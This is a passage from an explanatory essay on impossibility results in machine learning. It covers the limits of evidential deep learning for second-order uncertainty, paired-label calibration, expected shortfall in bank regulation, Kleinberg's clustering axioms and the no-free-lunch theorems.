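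The person with the bent coin has second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability is right. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and they call chance in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. The difference matters to a doctor whose software gives a patient a 50% risk. If the software was trained on data from thousands of similar patients, the risk may really be 50%. If its training data included no such patients, the doctor should look for better evidence.

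### A network that outputs a range

Evidential deep learning is meant to measure both kinds of uncertainty with a single network. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each category, but an evidential network outputs a distribution over the possible probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually a beta distribution, which depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. Setting both numbers to 1 makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone who starts from that belief and then sees a coin land heads 50 times and tails 50 times should end up with a = b = 51, which puts the coin's chance of heads between about 0.4 and 0.6.

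*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 evidential methods published since 2018. Their main attraction is that they need less computation than the usual alternative, which is to train several networks and compare them. They also learn from ordinary data with one label per example. However, a label records only what happened, so the data don't show how wide the distribution representing the network's epistemic uncertainty should be.

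### Why single outcomes cannot reward honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards an honest report of a single probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do the same for these distributions. They concluded that none seems to, for a reason the two coins illustrate.

Suppose a forecaster makes some report R about a coin and pays a penalty of L(R, heads) or L(R, tails) after one toss. If the forecaster's belief about the chance of heads has an average of m, the expected penalty is

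m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

This formula depends on the belief only through m. A forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair has m = 0.5, and so does one who thinks every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Any report therefore has the same expected penalty for both forecasters. A report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no loss can make honesty the single best choice for both.

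Extra coin tosses do not help if the loss scores each toss separately. A given report gets the same average penalty on five heads in 10 tosses as on 5,000 heads in 10,000, although a forecaster who has seen 10,000 tosses should be far more certain of the coin's probability of heads than one who has seen 10.

This simple argument is more reliable than the paper's theorems, which are also meant to rule out losses that let an honest report tie with others. The first theorem is too strong as stated. The Brier score, applied to the average of the belief, meets the theorem's conditions and gives an honest report the best expected score. But every other report with the same average gets the same score, so this loss gives a forecaster no reason to report the width of its belief honestly.

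### A width chosen by the developer

Many evidential methods average an ordinary loss over the network's distribution of possible probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that this rewards false certainty. With the Brier score, a uniform distribution over a coin's chance of heads has an average penalty of 1/3 whichever way the coin lands, while certainty that the chance is 0.5 has a penalty of 1/4. A narrower distribution with the same average always has a lower penalty, so the network minimises its loss by reporting complete certainty, even if it has seen only two tosses.

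Developers prevent this by adding a penalty for narrow distributions, with a weight λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the result for a wide class of methods. In a common version for yes-or-no questions, a network with unlimited data and a true probability of p does best by reporting

a = 1 + p/λ and b = 1 + (1 − p)/λ

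This is the belief of someone who has seen 1/λ tosses, no matter how many examples the network had. For a fair coin, the formula gives:

| λ | Tosses the report implies | Standard deviation of the reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 |

With unlimited data, the standard deviation should be zero. The reported uncertainty instead depends on a number that the developer picked before training.

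Shen and colleagues also found that the 2022 paper wrongly treated the entropy of a completely certain belief as zero, when it is minus infinity. This error invalidates the proofs of two of the paper's three theorems, and one of those two theorems is false. The formula above still supports the paper's main criticism for every positive λ.

### Tests on trained networks

To measure the problem, Jürgens and colleagues generated 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the standard for how uncertain a network should be. This is possible only in a simulation, where researchers can create as much new data as they like.

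Their task had one input, x, and a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, all with x below 0.5, and the researchers tested the networks on values up to 1. An evidential network trained without a penalty on narrowness reported almost no uncertainty about this probability at any x. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened its range, but the range still differed substantially from the standard, especially where there had been no training data. Other values of λ, up to 0.5, did not fix this.

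A second type of method averages the network's distribution into one probability before scoring it. The two coin beliefs then get the same score, so training does not favor either one. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only its random starting weights, the reported uncertainty varied widely between runs.

The standard is itself imperfect because it depends on the type of network. If a network is too simple for the task, all 100 copies may agree on a wrong answer. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the standard as a reference rather than the true uncertainty.

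Shen and colleagues tested networks on real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. As they increased the training data, the networks became more accurate, but their reported second-order uncertainty stayed almost constant, as the formula implies.

The theory preceded these experiments, although evidential networks had been in use for about four years when the first of Bengs and colleagues' two papers appeared. The mechanism in the theory also matches the failure, so this is one of the more successful predictions from an impossibility argument. None of these studies identifies anyone who was harmed by relying on the reported uncertainty.

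### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

Evidential networks have done well in tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Jürgens and colleagues point out that these tests measure only how inputs rank by uncertainty. A network passes if it tends to give unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than familiar ones, even if every uncertainty estimate is ten times too small.

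This defence of the methods is reasonable for some uses. A hospital could send the 5% of scans with the highest reported uncertainty to a specialist without knowing what the figures mean, but it could not use those figures to conclude that a patient's risk lies between 40% and 60%.

Shen and colleagues argue that the networks are detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes a + b towards a large number on familiar data, and some methods also push it towards a small number on examples of unfamiliar data. An established detection method does almost the same thing but is not described in terms of beliefs or probabilities of probabilities. In their CIFAR-10 tests, detection always improved as λ got smaller, although a smaller λ makes the network report more certainty about familiar images. Good detection is therefore poor evidence that the reported uncertainty is right.

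### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble avoids the impossibility by measuring uncertainty as the disagreement between several networks' predictions, rather than using a loss to train a network to report its own uncertainty. The developer trains the networks with different random starting weights or different samples of the data.

Running an ensemble of networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so some developers use distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's whole range of predictions. Shen and colleagues note that the 2023 impossibility result doesn't apply to distillation, because the result concerns losses that compare a belief with an outcome, while distillation compares the belief with a target distribution that the developer already has. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, distilled networks generally beat the other evidential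 methods at detecting unfamiliar images and at recognising their own mistakes. Their version, which trains each member of the ensemble on a random subset of the data, also became less uncertain as the amount of data grew.

Training the ensemble still takes as much compute, and the distilled network can only be as good as its target. If all the members make the same mistake, their predictions will agree and the distilled network will copy their false confidence.

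### Two answers to the same question

A second toss of the same coin provides the missing information. If the coin is known to be fair, two tosses match with probability 1/2. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, they match with probability 2/3, because many of the possible coins strongly favour one side. A loss that scores both tosses together can therefore distinguish the two beliefs.

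*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. It uses two independent labels for each input, such as two people's answers about the same photograph. A network is trained to predict the first label, then the second after being given the first. If the network already has the right probabilities, seeing the first label doesn't change its prediction for the second. The size of any change shows how much the network was missing.

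For an answer y, the estimated variance of the true probability is

P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)]

For a coin known to be fair, the formula gives 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) = 0. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, seeing heads once raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula then gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The network needs no special loss because the ordinary log score is proper for predictions of pairs.

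Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each image. This let them compare a network's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. They also made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each image. The table compares the squared error that each method estimated for its own probabilities with the actual squared error:

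| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Paired labels (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change when the task got harder, though its actual error nearly tripled. The networks made the same mistake, so disagreement between them could not reveal it. The method with paired labels was accurate on both versions of the task.

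The method also worked on text, in a small experiment in which a language model generated statements about the digits of π. Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 10%, but 40% after being shown the same statement as an expert's answer. The statement's confidence score is the ratio of the two, 25%. If the model is calibrated, an expert would never make at most 75% of the statements with that score. The share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. However, a few malformed statements got scores of 10,000 or more, when the maximum should be 1, so the guarantee can fail badly on unusual text.

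Two labels per input reveal the average and variance of the possible probabilities but not the full shape of their distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per input, with each label adding detail about the distribution. It also describes a way to correct an ordinary model without retraining it, using a separate set of inputs with several labels each. For example, a developer could take all the inputs to which the model assigns a probability of 50% and check how often labels for the same input agree.

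*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to estimate the remaining error from such pairs. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't require them. It calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that get the same distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the distribution's average implies. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, did worst among the methods designed to meet such a standard.

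Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it can't check the width of a distribution. Its error measure compares two quantities that always differ by the squared gap between the outcome's frequency and the distribution's average, so the width cancels out. For a fair coin, a model that is certain the probability of heads is 0.5 and a model that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would both score perfectly.

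Paired labels are easy to get when people label photographs, but impossible to get for many of the predictions discussed earlier. A particular borrower either repays a particular loan or defaults on it, and nobody can repeat the loan to get a second outcome.

### Expected shortfall

Banks faced a similar impossibility result, but a much smaller change was enough to deal with it. For years, regulators had used value at risk to decide how much capital banks need against trading losses. A 97.5% value at risk is the loss a bank should exceed on only 2.5% of days. It doesn't measure how large the losses are on those days, so a 2% chance of losing £1 million and a 2% chance of losing £1 billion both have a value at risk of zero. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, is £800,000 in the first case and £800 million in the second.

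In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), Tilmann Gneiting showed that no score gives a forecaster a reason to report expected shortfall honestly when that is the only number reported. An example with the worst 10% of days shows why:

| Investment | Possible losses | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 on 5% of days, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| A or B, decided by a fair coin | 20 on 2.5% of days, 10 on 50%, otherwise 0 | 12.5 |

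If a score rewarded honesty, 10 would be the best report for both A and B. The expected score for the third investment is the average of those for A and B, so 10 would be the best report there too, even though the right answer is 12.5.

Some people in finance took this to mean that nobody could check forecasts of expected shortfall against actual losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, still proposed switching to expected shortfall in 2012 and adopted it in 2016. Under the new standard, banks that use their own models calculate capital from expected shortfall, but regulators still test the models with value at risk. A trading desk should have two or three losses a year beyond its 99% value at risk. If it has more than 12, it must stop using its own model to calculate capital. Researchers also developed direct tests of expected shortfall, which can detect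 a bad forecast without a score that ranks all forecasts.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel then showed in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that a score can reward honesty if the forecaster reports value at risk and expected shortfall together. In the example, the 90% value at risk is 10 for A and 0 for B, so the two investments no longer have the same correct report and the contradiction disappears. Once value at risk is known, expected shortfall is an average of the losses beyond it, and scoring an average is easy. Banks already calculated value at risk, so reporting it too took little extra work.

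Reporting a second number solved the problem because both numbers depend only on how often losses of each size occur, which a bank can estimate as its daily results accumulate. Having an evidential network report another number would not help in the same way. The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias are equally likely to land heads on a single toss, so the missing information has to come from a second toss of the same coin.

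## Why did the theorems on clustering and universal learning change so little?

The argument about second-order uncertainty described a real fault in networks that developers were already using. Two much better-known theorems have had no comparable success and little effect on the methods people use. One is about clustering, which means sorting items into groups of similar ones, as when a shop divides its customers into types. The other, called "no free lunch", is about learning from examples in general, and many people take it to mean that no learning method is better than any other.

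### Three axioms for clustering

Jon Kleinberg, who later helped to prove the fairness theorem, published *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* in 2002. In his definition, a clustering method takes the distance between every pair of points and divides the points into clusters. The distances can be any positive numbers, even ones that would not fit on a map. He considered three axioms:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the clusters.
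- **Richness:** every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the clusters stay the same if distances within clusters shrink and distances between clusters grow.

No clustering method satisfies richness, consistency and scale invariance together, as an example with three points A, B and C shows. Richness requires that some distances put all three points in one cluster and that others give the clusters {A, B} and {C}. By consistency, the method must then return one cluster whenever all the distances are small enough, say at most 5. It must also return {A, B} and {C} whenever A and B are close enough, say at most 1 apart, and C is far enough from both, say at least 20. If A and B are 0.1 apart and C is 5 from each, the method returns one cluster. Multiplying every distance by 4 puts A and B 0.4 apart and C 20 from each, so the method returns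 two clusters, but scale invariance requires the result to stay the same.

Any two of the axioms are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which joins the closest points first and continues until a stopping rule ends the process. For points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, three such rules work as follows:

| Stopping rule | Clusters | Axiom broken | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at two clusters | {0, 1, 3} and {7} | Richness | The rule never gives three clusters |
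| Join points at most 1.5 apart | {0, 1}, {3} and {7} | Scale invariance | Doubling all distances separates 0 and 1 |
| Join points at most a quarter of the largest distance apart | {0, 1}, {3} and {7} | Consistency | Moving the last point from 7 to 11 joins 3 to the first cluster |

The popular method k-means breaks consistency even though its user fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. It chooses k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. In Kleinberg's version, the centres must be data points. Suppose A, B, C and D are all 10 apart, E is 11 from each of them, and the user wants two clusters. Choosing E and one other point as centres gives a total of 3 × 10² = 300, while choosing two of the first four gives 2 × 10² + 11² = 321. The clusters are therefore {A, B, C, D} and {E}.

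If the distance between A and B is now reduced to 1, and likewise for C and D, consistency requires the same clusters as before. But the total is 1 + 100 + 100 = 201 with E and A as centres, and 1 + 1 + 121 = 123 with A and C, so the method splits the old cluster and adds E to one of the halves.

### Which axiom is at fault?

It is hard to call this a failure of k-means, since most people would now see three clusters in the data: two close pairs and E. *Clustering Redemption* objects to the consistency axiom for the same reason. When a cluster has divided in two, it may be natural to ask for one more cluster, but the axiom doesn't allow it.

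Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David responded to the theorem in 2008 with *Measures of Clustering Quality*, which proposed axioms for a score that rates any given clustering, instead of for a method that picks one. Consistency then means only that shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them never makes the clustering's score worse. A different clustering's score may improve more and overtake it.

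The relative margin scores a clustering using one representative point from each cluster. For every other point, it divides the distance to its own cluster's representative by the distance to the nearest other representative. The score is the lowest average of these ratios over all choices of representatives, and lower is better. Multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. Shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them never raises it. Every clustering also gets the best score for some set of distances, except the two trivial ones, which put all the points in one cluster or each point in its own. The three axioms are therefore compatible when they are stated for scores of clusterings.

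To see the difference, take eight points in four close pairs, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31. Then move the last two pairs 980 further along:

| Clustering | Relative margin before | Relative margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two groups of four | 0.34 | 0.007 |

Dividing the points into four pairs is as good a clustering as before, but dividing them into two groups is now much better. Under Kleinberg's axiom, a method that had chosen the four pairs would have to keep them.

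The theorem still holds despite this reply, because always picking the clustering with the best score is itself a clustering method in Kleinberg's sense and must violate his version of consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David showed that the intuition behind the consistency axiom is weaker than the axiom itself, so violating the axiom need not be a fault.

Other researchers have changed different parts of the theorem. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) attributes the conflict to the richness axiom. Kleinberg had found that the conflict almost disappears if consistency allows clusters to split. A method can then satisfy this weaker consistency axiom and scale invariance, and still produce every division except the one that puts each point in its own cluster. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) extends the impossibility to networks and avoids it with a new consistency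 axiom. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) changes the output to a tree of clusters within clusters, for which versions of all three axioms are compatible. The method doesn't have to choose between the four pairs and the two groups, because a tree can contain both.

The axioms can also conflict for trivial reasons. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that scale invariance and richness are incompatible when there are only two points. There is only one distance, so every input is a rescaled version of every other. A scale-invariant method must therefore always give the same answer, but richness requires that it be able to produce both possible clusterings.

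Nobody seems to have traced a failure of a working system to one of these axioms. A Columbia University lecture suggests that the theorem gives some indication of why practitioners are usually dissatisfied with clustering algorithms, but the slide offers no evidence. Dissatisfied users would gain little by switching to a method that satisfies consistency. Suppose a shop has 21 customers spread evenly from 0 to 20 on some measure and one more at 22. Single linkage with two clusters satisfies consistency but puts the customer at 22 alone in a group. k-means violates consistency but divides the customers near the middle, which is probably what the shop wanted.

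People had also been using these methods long before the theorem appeared. Kleinberg wanted to explain why the field had no unified theory, not why a particular system had failed. Anyone who used k-means had already given up richness by choosing k, and usually didn't need it.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and all were bad. The other two kinds could be good or bad in four combinations. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three learners:

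| Truth about the two untried kinds | Learner predicts bad, bad | Learner predicts good, good | Learner predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, good | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

On average over all possible labels of the unseen cases, every learner gets half the answers right, the same as guessing. The learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one that expects the opposite. This holds for any number of kinds and any earlier experience.

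The result depends entirely on the equal weights in that average. Giving each row the same weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for each untried kind, so six bad bowls carry no information about the next one. If the first row has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the averages become 1.6, 0.4 and 1. In a 2023 lecture, *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, Sterkenburg answered "Well, yes" to the claim that all learners are equivalent in a universe where learning is impossible.

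Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a particular learner has to justify the weights that favour it, because other weights could favour the contrarian learner just as easily. He never claimed that all learners perform equally well in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly concludes that when two scientists use different methods, there is no basis, before seeing any evidence, for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

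Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights also need a justification, and that Wolpert did not provide one. They keep a weaker theorem that needs no weights. For every learner that uses only data, there is a situation where it does badly and another learner does well. In the last row of the table, for example, the first learner does badly and the contrarian gets both answers right. Like Arrow's theorem, this result guarantees that a bad case exists but not that anyone will encounter it.

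### Real data are not random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues measured how far real data are from the random coin tosses that the theorem assumes in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a typical random string needs a program about as long as the string itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹.

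A large collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 MB, and a collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB. If the reviews were random text, the chance of compressing them this far would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. Shuffling the data first raised the compressed sizes to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so order accounts for much of the structure in the reviews and less of the structure in the speech.

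These figures describe inputs, whereas the theorem averages over labels, so a test on labels is more relevant. A network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to store them in fewer bits, because only the labels it predicts poorly take up much space. Goldblum and colleagues used this method to compress the labels of most of the datasets they tried, even after counting the size of the network. The datasets came from standard collections, which probably contain more learnable problems than a random sample would. Still, if a dataset is learnable, its labels are not random, however it was chosen.

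Goldblum and colleagues also found that different problems share some structure. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each feature, and a network designed for photographs still made good predictions. This result counts against the common argument that, because of no free lunch, every problem needs a specially designed learner. Since the 1990s, developers have also replaced many specialised systems with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which assumptions to build into a model.

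A program can also choose between learners. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best, that model's accuracy on the examples will very probably exceed its accuracy on new data by less than 3.4 percentage points. This holds only if the new data come from the same source as the examples.

### Can past success justify a learner?

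Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that it is circular to defend today's learners on the grounds that they have worked so far. Learning from past problems which assumptions to use is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it as well. If every possible next problem is equally likely, past successes give no information about the next one.

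Their example is a function that gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three observations and gives −352 for 0. The rule f(x) = x seems simpler, but how simple a rule is depends on the language used to write it.

Ebtekar and colleagues favour Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In their version, the programs can use all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data.

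No computer can run this method exactly, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that it escapes the problem. He uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every learner that can run on a computer fails on some predictable string. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by always choosing a digit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. The program never learns to predict this string, but another program, written to reproduce it, predicts it perfectly.

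Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a more modest justification. Many standard methods take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules. Someone who assumes that a straight line fits the data reasonably well can prove that choosing the line with the smallest errors is better than choosing the one with the largest. The user still has to justify assuming a line, using what they know about the problem. I think this is the most practical answer, because an engineer has to defend only one assumption about one problem rather than a claim about the whole universe.

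### Are such theorems useful?

The computer scientist Ben Recht argues that theoretical limits on prediction are weak because practitioners can change the rules, for example by adding an input so that a perceptron can compute XOR. His argument fits clustering very well, because users can choose the number of clusters, ask for a tree of clusters or compare scores without losing anything they valued. It fits no free lunch less well, because the weaker theorem also applies to any replacement learner. Practitioners avoid the failures it describes because the problems they work on have structure.

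*Impossibility Results in AI* sorts theorems by mechanism into five categories: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. It places no free lunch under induction, and Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorem under trade-offs. Kleinberg's clustering theorem would also fit under trade-offs, but it is missing from the main table. Brcic and Yampolskiy left out many machine learning theorems because they considered them too narrow. They also complain that some theorems are too specific and that others rest on unstated assumptions. The first complaint fits the clustering theorem, which covers only methods that turn distances into a single division of the points. The second fits no free lunch because, although the theorem covers every learner, people who cite it as a warning often leave out its assumption that all possible problems are weighted equally.

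The survey also argues that impossibility theorems can guide research by showing which requirement or assumption to drop. The clustering theorem has guided theorists in this way, and they were still publishing new versions of the axioms in 2026, but there is little sign that their work changed which methods people use. No free lunch encouraged some researchers to expect general-purpose learners to fail, which turned out to be misleading, but it also led to more precise theorems. Goldblum and colleagues proved that if labels are random, no classifier of limited size can do much better than chance on a large enough dataset, because doing so would compress labels that cannot be compressed. Learning therefore requires structure that a model can capture.

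*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes a similar point about the amount of data. In a common textbook version of no free lunch, which relies on inputs being spread evenly over all the possibilities, a learner can fail badly if it has seen no more than half of them. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so no dataset could include half of them. But if most real inputs come from a much smaller set, far fewer examples can ensure that a model performs about as well on new data as in training.

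Researchers still use the no free lunch theorem to explain failures. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) applies it to false statements by language models, arguing that training cannot show which of several possible patterns will hold for new cases. This is too strong as a general explanation, because models answer many new questions far better than chance. It works better for facts without a pattern, such as the birthdays discussed earlier, because the theorem's assumption that all answers are equally likely is nearly true for them.
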